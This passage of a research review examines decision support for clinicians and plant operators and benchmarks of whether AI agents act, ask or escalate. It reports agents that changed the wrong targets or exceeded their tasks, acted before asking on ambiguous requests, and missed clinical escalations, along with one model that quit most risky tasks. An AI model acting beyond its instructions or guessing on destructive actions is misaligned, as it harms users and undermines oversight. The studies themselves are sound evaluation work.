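For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) chose cases in which doctors could reasonably disagree about treatment, whereas most experimenters choose cases with a known right answer so they can score the results. Twenty-five intensive care fellows, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, thought aloud as they worked through four real sepsis cases. One patient's low blood pressure could have come from sepsis, liver failure or both. Another patient, a woman in her eighties, might have needed a ventilator if she received fluids. Hart and the charge nurse argued about the same kinds of ambiguity and danger in Henderson.

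The team designed seven displays. Each doctor treated one patient without AI and three with the help of different displays from that set. The displays used a working model that looked up the 100 most similar past patients. Depending on the display, doctors could see what was unusual about the case, the risk of death or of needing stronger drugs, what other clinicians had done, or a recommended treatment. The team traced how this information changed the doctors' reasoning. It planted no errors and had no correct answers to score against.

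Merely mentioning a treatment had a large effect. For one patient, a man in his seventies with worsening breathing, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and 9 of those 12 prescribed them. Of the 6 doctors without AI, one considered them. The doctors who had treated the real patient decided to give no fluids and to continue several drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows which choice would have been best for him, so the displays may have reminded the nine doctors of a good option or led them to choose a poor one.

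Flagging something odd about a patient had a different effect. One display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, although her notes described a recent heart scan that showed none. The flag made the case look more ambiguous at first, so four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Features that the patient shared with similar cases had no visible influence on anyone. This may help explain why the annotations in the nursing experiment achieved so little, if they mostly marked data that fitted the usual picture, but five doctors are too few to establish this.

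Doctors also used uncertain predictions in a way that the trauma clinicians had not anticipated. One physician interviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues complained about a label of medium risk: "is it recommended, or is it not?" In the sepsis experiment, however, a doctor who saw that a patient was as likely as not to need stronger drugs took this as a reason to learn more by quickly giving a small amount of fluid and watching the response. A physician in a care team observed by Sivaraman and colleagues stated the underlying principle: "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A small trial dose can therefore serve as a test, provided that the patient can safely wait for the result and tolerate the dose.

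The doctors seldom accepted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, and did so only when it had led them to a new explanation of the case. They were more easily swayed by other clinicians' behaviour. In four instances, a doctor backed away from a plan after seeing that very few others had chosen it. That is sensible if the others knew something relevant, but a treatment that few doctors choose can still be right for an unusual patient. When discussing early sepsis, however, clinicians said they followed protocols with little hesitation, and one thought delay probably did more harm than "being heavy handed up front". The discretion the experiment studied may therefore be narrowest in the first minutes, when the flag in Henderson appeared.

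### Simulated chemical plants

Control rooms differ from these bedside experiments because the process responds to what the operator does. Research groups in Turin and Dublin built a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and used it to compare four set-ups. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, and analyses data from 87 of them. The first group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had the filtered alarms with on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI adviser, which detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure adapted to the plant's state.

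Every group faced three faults. In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In scenario 3, the hardest, a cooling system fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The table gives the main statistically significant effects of each addition, compared with the set-up before it.

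| Addition | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered alarms | Fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | No difference | Fewer failures and longer control of the reactor, but less accurate settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor results, but fewer of the best ones too | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster and more accurate, with safer outcomes | More alarms acknowledged |

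The AI adviser clearly helped operators with the two simpler faults, mostly by making them faster. In the alarm flood, it changed almost nothing except how many alarms they acknowledged, and operators can acknowledge an alarm without dealing with its cause. The adviser did not significantly change the share of operators who failed in any scenario.

In Scenario 3, the alarm filter lowered the failure rate and the AI adviser did not, which suggests that reducing alarms matters more than adding advice. The evidence is weak because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests comparing the groups with and without filtered alarms, so one or two would probably look significant by chance, and the p-value for failures was not far below the usual threshold. The group with the AI adviser already had the filter, which left less room for improvement. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the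 study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

Another reason the advice didn't help could be that nobody could repair the cooling system from the control room. A field operator had to do it, and the participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes, by which time the experimenters assumed the repair would be complete. Even perfect advice could only help the participant keep the reactor safe until then. This experiment comes closest of them all to a realistic handover, but it assumes that the most uncertain part goes to plan. Participants did not have to decide whether to call the field operator or what to report, and the repair was never late.

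*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment in which 47 participants used a formaldehyde plant simulator, some with AI recommendations and some without. The AI support reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness. A lighter workload helps during an alarm flood, but on a quiet shift it could also mean that the operator is less involved in the process, which Bainbridge and Endsley warned about.

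Abbas and colleagues summarise a similar result from nuclear power. In the experiment, 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new plant operators had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. A decision support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Like the formaldehyde experiments, this one compared performance with and without decision support. Such a comparison can show that operators benefit from sound advice, but not what they do when the advice is wrong and the plant is already in trouble, which is the question the nursing experiment raised.

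### How people judge an AI's misses

Somebody has to judge how good a system is before staff can rely on it to the right degree. Müller (2025) studied that judgement in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In the first of three experiments, 33 members of the public and students watched 48 sequences of ten images that showed people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings.

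Müller made the highlights by hand so that a third of the sequences had no errors, a third had plausible misses (the missed person was hard to see or in an unusual posture), and a third had implausible misses (the person stood in plain sight). The average ratings were 95, 66 and 54, respectively. People were therefore somewhat more forgiving of misses they could imagine making themselves, but most of the drop in ratings came from missing anyone at all. Even when the missed person was barely visible, the rating was only about 70.

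The position of the missed person had the largest effect on the ratings. An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Yet for a plausible miss, the AI scored 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks. Participants were rating the consequences of the error as well as the AI's ability to detect people.

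Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. A railway judging whether a train is safe should care more about the detector missing a person on the tracks than one on a distant platform. But an engineer estimating how often the detector will fail should treat both misses as evidence of the same weakness. An auditor who sees only harmless misses could approve a detector that would miss people on the tracks just as often. The same problem could arise on a ward, where staff may forgive a sepsis alert for missing patients who recovered anyway and lose faith in it after one death, although neither reaction reflects the alert's sensitivity.

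Ratings also depended on how the question was asked. Sequences with implausible misses averaged 69 when participants rated each image in turn, but 54 when they rated the whole sequence at once. A safety audit could therefore pass or fail the same system depending on the questionnaire. Participants in this experiment saw the original image beside the AI's version and had time to compare the two. Operators seldom can, so they could overlook an error at work that they would judge harshly in such a comparison.

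### Students, short sessions and nobody to call

The table shows how the experiments differ in who took part, how much of the advice was wrong and whether anyone else was available to help. These differences affect how far the results apply to a real ward or control room.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 450 students, 12 nurses | Yes, from slightly to badly misleading | None |
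| Mammography | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | None |
| Trauma | 35 clinicians | 3 of 12 recommendations | None |
| Sepsis | 25 intensive care fellows | None planted | None, though doctors prepared a plan to present to colleagues |
| Formaldehyde plant | 92, mostly students | None planted | In scenario 3, an imaginary field operator |
| Trains | 33 people from a university's participant pool | Misses in 32 of 48 sequences | None |

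Students are easier to recruit in large numbers, and hospitals and plants do employ beginners. But students have no similar past cases to compare with the software's prediction, so the results from nurses and chemical engineering students may overstate both how much good advice helps and how much bad advice harms. Expertise does not guarantee that people will use advice well, though. Experienced clinicians ignored good advice in the trauma experiment, and many experienced radiologists followed bad advice in the mammography experiment.

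The short sessions probably bias the results the other way. A doctor in the sepsis experiment spent 30 to 45 minutes on the task, while a nurse may use the same warning system for years. Complacency and alert fatigue take time to develop. Participants who know that researchers are watching and have just heard that the AI can make mistakes are also likely to be more alert than someone at the end of a night shift. But staff who use a system for years may learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can learn from 12 patients.

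Errors are also more common in these experiments than they would be in a well-made system, because researchers have to plant enough of them to measure their effect. About a quarter of the advice in the trauma experiment was wrong, as was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment. In the earlier example of a ward of 1,000 patients, the system misjudged 102, or about 10%. People who see errors more often should find it easier to stay suspicious, so a rare error could be more dangerous than these experiments suggest.

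When software stays silent until it raises an alert, staff can see a much higher error rate than in any of these experiments. On the same ward, 86% of the alerts were wrong. Staff who see only the alerts learn that the software is usually wrong, whereas seeing a score for every patient would teach them that it is usually right. None of the experiments with planted errors gave participants a long run of false alarms followed by a true one, so they are better evidence about following bad advice than about ignoring good warnings.

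Escalation is almost absent from this research. The experiments ended once participants had rated their concern, chosen a treatment, adjusted a valve or graded an AI. No participant had to choose between acting and calling a senior colleague, persuade someone who disagreed, or decide what to do when nobody answered the phone. At the hospital where Mastrianni and colleagues based their cases, two doctors usually lead the kind of resuscitation they studied, and a more senior surgeon may join them for the worst injuries. The sepsis doctors prepared their plans as if for a morning round, where a senior doctor would normally approve or change them, but no such doctor took part.

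The nursing experiment still matters for escalation, because concern prompts a nurse to call someone. If a misleading prediction lowers that concern, the nurse doesn't call, however well the hospital has arranged the rest of the escalation path. If the nurse does call, a doctor who opens the same screen will see the same red bar and may be wrong about the same patients, which removes much of the benefit of calling.

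Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could give nurses the same ten patients and a button to call a doctor, show the prediction to only half of the doctors, and leave some of the calls unanswered. They would have to count needless treatments and calls as well as missed emergencies, since a nurse who called about every patient would miss no emergencies.

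## Tests of AI systems that must act, ask or escalate

Researchers have tested how AI systems choose between acting and calling for help, a choice that the experiments with people left out. Most of these tests involve software, office work and form-based decisions. Researchers can run thousands of cases with known right answers and count how often a system acts when it should have asked.

### Eight models and their thresholds

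DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula sets when an agent should ask, also measured when language models actually ask. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Qwen3.5 (9B and 397B), GPT-5 (nano and mini), Llama (3.3 70B and 4 Maverick) and Mistral (Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B). In the four main datasets, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

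Each case took two turns. In the first, the model made a yes-or-no prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose between acting on it and escalating to a person. Cases usually included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This figure varied between cases, so the researchers could measure how the chance of being right affected a model's choice, separately from the model's estimate of its own ability.

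All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's results and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it tended to act even when the stated accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, and the two Qwen models had thresholds of 56% and 81%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the signal was close to certain. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger GPT-5 model had the lower threshold of its pair and the larger Qwen model had the higher.

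None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody told the models in these runs how bad a mistake would be. The differences matter once that is specified. If a mistake counts as a loss of 4 and asking as a loss of 1, GPT-5-mini would tend to act on a case with a 65% chance of being right, where acting has an expected loss of 1.4 and asking would be better. GPT-5-nano would tend to ask about a case with an 85% chance of being right, where acting has an expected loss of only 0.6 and would be better. A hospital that replaced one model with the other in a routine update would change its escalation policy without anyone deciding to.

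To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers withheld the stated accuracy and found which stated value had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, although the models' actual averages were between 75% and 80%. It was also one of the most cautious models, so confidence and caution need separate tests. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Because the method infers confidence from behaviour, it would mislead if withholding the stated accuracy changed a model's caution for some other reason.

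### Repairs by prompting and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models towards the right threshold for escalating when a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above 75%.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
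| The signal and the price of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The signal and more time to reason | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B overall, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Giving it the price alone did almost nothing either. Combining the two worked much better, presumably because the model needed both a reason to weigh the costs and room to do the calculation.

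Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the price of a mistake and comparing the result with the price of asking. The trained model chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the signal, correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, typically 75% to 85% and usually too high. This error seldom mattered when prices were very high or low, but at the price in the table, correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%.

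So the training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. A hospital would have to supply that probability for each kind of case, for example with a running estimate like the one Shaikh proposed, based on past results.

Other developers train agents to ask about vague instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. A high asking rate is weak evidence of good judgement, however. Some rival methods asked about vague instructions nearly as often but had much lower overall accuracy, so they must have asked more needless questions about clear ones.

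### Agents that guess

In most real work, nobody stops an agent after each step to offer it the choice of escalating. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents under those conditions with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine tasks such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote each task in 32 versions (2,208 prompts in all), varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The computing environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran in sealed containers with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program checked what they had changed.

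Ji and colleagues found that in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it crossed a boundary by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. The agents did not act in many runs, so the figure was lower as a share of all runs, at 27.0% to 46.3% depending on the agent. The abstract presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the findings and the results table show that it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

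Vague targets caused the largest drop in performance. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target in full to 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one". The agents still acted in 36% to 81% of the runs with the vaguest targets. They usually picked a plausible candidate from the surrounding files, much as the agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only test data.

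Warnings of wide impact made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or live system. These averages could hide more caution over unclear instructions, because an agent with a clear instruction has no reason to hold back in either case. But if agents had held back mainly where the target was unclear, the share of correct actions among those they did take should have risen. It rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%. The agents seem to have ignored the consequences of a mistake.

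*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which standing instructions told models to ask when a request was ambiguous. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked through 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Of these, 45 were ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The models changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. They did so in 76% of runs where the item belonged to a thread or a series, but in only 11% where it stood alone. Some of the failures may therefore come from not noticing the ambiguity rather than from disregarding the instruction. Whether a question was needed is also debatable in some cases, since human reviewers agreed that one was necessary in 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

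A stricter policy of confirming before each change cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested with it. It also lowered task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

An agent's success count can hide how often it guessed what a request meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, reviewed 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent made its choice while at least two readings of the request were still open, and it had received an answer to a question in only 3 of the 78.

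### What prompts a question

The coding agents in UnderSpecBench asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not when a mistake would have wider effects. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, an agent can ask a question that someone can answer, such as which branch to delete, whereas a large potential impact signals danger without identifying a missing fact. No agent refused outright in more than 2.5% of runs.

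How often a model asks also depends on the kind of work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks that agents could otherwise complete, ran agents to check whether each detail mattered, and produced 285 altered tasks. The agents could ask a simulated user for the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on tasks using a variety of software tools, but in 11% of runs on code repair. The corresponding rates were 97% and 81% for GPT-5.2, and 50% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

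On the tool tasks, removing details cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 47%, and letting it ask questions raised the rate to 78%. GPT-5.2 gained about as much overall, but less than half as much per question. A single sentence about the user could also change how often a model asked and how much it achieved. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs and made 56% of the possible progress. When they told it that a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 and made 65%. Anyone who writes "do not disturb the consultant unless necessary" into a system's instructions is setting an escalation threshold, perhaps unintentionally.

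*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of information that an instruction can lack: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do. It tested five models (two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, plus GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with 20,160 runs across 48 tasks. The table gives some of the averages.

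| Information supplied | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row partly reflects the scoring, which counted violations of rules the agents hadn't been told. The agents could have asked about them, but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of the agents' questions by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's results under full information. For missing goals, this raised the share of runs that succeeded on both counts from 12.5% to 36.6%. For missing constraints, the share rose only to 3.2%.

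An agent that lacks a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but an agent that lacks a constraint can finish the task without meeting an obstacle. This pattern is worrying for medicine. The order in Henderson lacked such a constraint, and nothing in it would have prompted Hart's objection.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether ambiguous information is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could alert the agent to a gap. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, missing information did more harm, but nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. When the estimated benefit of answers is included, agents did better with missing goals (36.6%) than with ambiguous ones (31.6%), although missing context and missing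 constraints still did more harm than ambiguous ones. The most likely explanation is that agents can act on an ambiguous instruction more easily than on an incomplete one and are less likely to ask about it. If so, ambiguity is more dangerous wherever a wrong guess does harm and someone is available to answer.

How often agents asked for clarification depended as much on the harness as on the model. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, Huang and colleagues' agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Ji and colleagues found a similar difference with a single model, Codex-5.1-mini. It asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and in 10.5% in another, where it more often stopped after giving a plan, without asking a question. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published test of a model to predict how a product built on that model will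 behave.

### Permission to stop and the timing of help

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether telling agents they could quit made them safer. They compared 12 models on 144 simulated scenarios in which the agent had tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks, and its instructions left out something important. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Listing the situations in which they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

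The models behind these averages responded very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks under the detailed instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit 12%, and its score rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost no helpfulness despite quitting so often, which is odd. It may have been failing at those tasks anyway, since its score started at only about 1 out of 3, or the scoring model may have given credit for a well-explained stop. All the scenarios were risky by design, so the study could not measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a safe task.

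The detailed instruction would not work on a ward as written, because it required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any action it might take next. With a patient in shock, the agent could not rule out negative consequences from any treatment or from withholding treatment.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents working with a simulated person, played by GPT-4.1, on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. When GPT-4.1 was also the agent, its success rate on coding tasks rose from 39% alone to 52% with a partner it could consult, and to 64% when the partner volunteered information at a fixed point. The corresponding rates on research tasks were 13%, 67% and 70%. Llama 3.1 8B gained almost nothing from a partner, so a weak agent may be unable to use the help.

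The volunteered information helped the agent complete 27 tasks that had failed under the partnership, but it also caused 13 that had succeeded to fail. For research tasks alone, the figures were 8 and 7. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to interventions that came too early or distracted the agent with things it already knew. The timing was fixed in advance, so a person who watched for the right moment might do better, although Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that this is hard to keep up.

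Requiring explicit human authorisation prevented unauthorised actions in all 35 tasks that involved protected actions, such as changing a booking. Letting the agent ask questions prevented them in only 51% of the tasks, and letting the person comment on its work did so in 54%. The perfect score is almost guaranteed by design, because protected actions cannot run until a person approves them. It does not show that the approvals were sound. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which may mean either that most requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them.

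### Clinical messages and air traffic

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the medical study closest to this section's problem. The researchers wrote 400 short episodes about updating notes, looking up evidence, answering patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. In each, the system had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. The same scenario appeared with complete information, a missing fact, an outdated summary, conflicting sources, and a danger sign that arrived after the request. For a routine repeat prescription, for instance, the system had to ask a question when the dose was missing and escalate when symptoms of excess thyroid hormone appeared after the request.

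The five models were small and anyone can download them. The largest had 9.7 billion parameters. Even when told that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The largest model was right in 97% of episodes with complete information and 94% of those with an outdated summary, but only 78% of those with conflicting sources.

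Models often failed by asking for clarification when they should have escalated. When the episode required escalation, the largest model escalated in 68% of cases and asked for clarification in another 29%. One of the smaller models asked in 70% of cases and escalated in 10%. The models often named the danger sign in their written reasons. An unnecessary question in an office task wastes a minute, so benchmarks for office work tend to treat asking as the safe choice. But asking a caller with chest pain for more detail can be the wrong choice, even if the question is a good one.

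The models' stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. A rule that escalated whenever confidence was low brought no improvement. A simple program that searched the text for phrases suggesting conflict, missing facts or danger worked much better, cutting missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. When Zheng and colleagues reworded 30 of the trigger phrases, however, the program detected none of the new versions.

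The program also raised false alarms, escalating 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not need it. Nearly a third of the test episodes needed escalation. On a nurse line where only 2% of calls did, a rule with the 17% false-alarm rate would produce about ten needless escalations for each correct one. A single author decided the right action for every episode, and no clinician checked those decisions, so the error rates measure how often the program departed from that author's policy.

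Clinicians' judgements can also be an unreliable standard. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home by urgency. Two other physicians reviewed the 17 cases where the agent's urgency rating most exceeded the one chosen by a majority of clinicians, and they sided with the agent in 88% to 94% of them. The original majority had seen no issue in 9 of the 17. The agent had often reacted to a trend or a large swing in blood pressure when the latest reading looked harmless. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be correct, but reviewing cases that an agent escalated cannot reveal the ones it missed.

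In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents with an adapted version of the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, a British air traffic control company. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. Neither is a language model. Instructors watched each agent control three half-hour simulations and wrote the same kind of report they write for trainees. An assessor then gave an overall grade in four areas.

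In January 2025, the Falcon agent was satisfactory only in coordination, which here meant delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. The Hawk agent was not satisfactory in any category. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination. Both agents were unsatisfactory in safety every time they were assessed.

Yet the assessor wrote, in comments on safety for both agents, that aircraft stayed the required distance apart, so both agents would have passed an automatic count of violations. The instructors apply a stricter standard, under which the aircraft must stay apart even if the controller issues no further instructions, and they noted six occasions on which Hawk had failed to ensure this. The standard therefore covers the last question of an escalation path, which is what happens if nobody responds. It is also hard to reduce to a formula,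 which is a good reason to use expert graders. When at least seven of them graded each of 19 runs, their grades were reasonably consistent, and no less so for agents than for human trainees. However, the assessment left out radio communication and negotiation with neighbouring sectors, so the agents never had to call anyone.

### From software to wards and plants

In most of these tests, the ambiguity is about what somebody wants. The person who asked for an email to be forwarded knows which one they meant, so one question settles it. In Henderson, nobody knew whether the woman had sepsis, so Hart could not have found out by asking the charge nurse what she meant. Escalation on a ward or in a control room has to bring in another test or someone with more skill or authority. An agent that has learned to ask users good questions has not necessarily learned when to escalate.

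The tests also simplify the person at the other end.

| Test | Systems tested | Who responded when the system asked or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B | A recorded human decision, always right |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek V4 | Nobody |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Nobody |
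| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash | A simulated user who knew the missing details |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 | Nobody |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Nobody; quitting ended the task |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and 4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B | A simulated person |
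| Zheng and colleagues | Five small open models | Nobody |
| Carvell and colleagues | Hawk and Falcon | Nobody |

No situation in these tests got worse while the system waited for a reply. The tests barely penalized waiting, so a system tuned to do well on them could ask too often or too late when a patient's blood pressure is falling. They measure the trigger for escalation, but the other four elements of the path are either left out or assumed to work.

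*OperAItor* (2026), on AI agents for chemical processes, points out that an agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings on an automatic shutdown sooner. Checking a recommendation therefore means working out how the plant would respond to it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, warns that any real use needs a site-specific safety review, validated plant models and a person accountable for approval.

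The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to a ward or a plant. Some patterns are more likely to, because they recur across tasks and models: models differ widely, show little caution in response to high stakes, and ask few questions about unstated constraints. Ji and colleagues also found that agents exceeded their task most often on systems that are shared, as a power grid is. This happened in 60% of runs that involved deployment and traffic control and 77% of those that involved infrastructure, compared with at most 38% elsewhere.

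The newest models in the table, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, are no longer the latest. Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to polish their paper but did not test it. Newer models may well ask at better moments, but more capable models have not reliably done so thus far. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed least often in the office tasks but completed fewer of them than most of the other models. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the larger model had a higher threshold than the smaller one in one model family and a lower threshold in another. A hospital or grid operator would have to test when each new version asks, using the operator's own harness and cases, before letting it act.

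## Warning systems in hospitals: trials and monitoring

Hospitals have used automated warnings for years, so researchers can study whether they help real patients. An alert helps only if the software raises it for the right patient, staff notice it and act on it, and the action benefits the patient. Researchers have studied whether the software flags the right patients far more than they have studied the later steps, partly because they can do so from stored records.

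### Does the alert pick out the right patients?

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

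The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, at the alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, with a positive predictive value of 12%. It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 183 of those, about one in 38, involved patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly on their own. For the other flagged patients with sepsis, the alert repeated what the doctors apparently knew.

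Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 at other hospitals.

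Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. When the team set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

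On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

In calculating the 60%, the team also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

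Most of these figures treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction, although the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

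### Who counts as having sepsis

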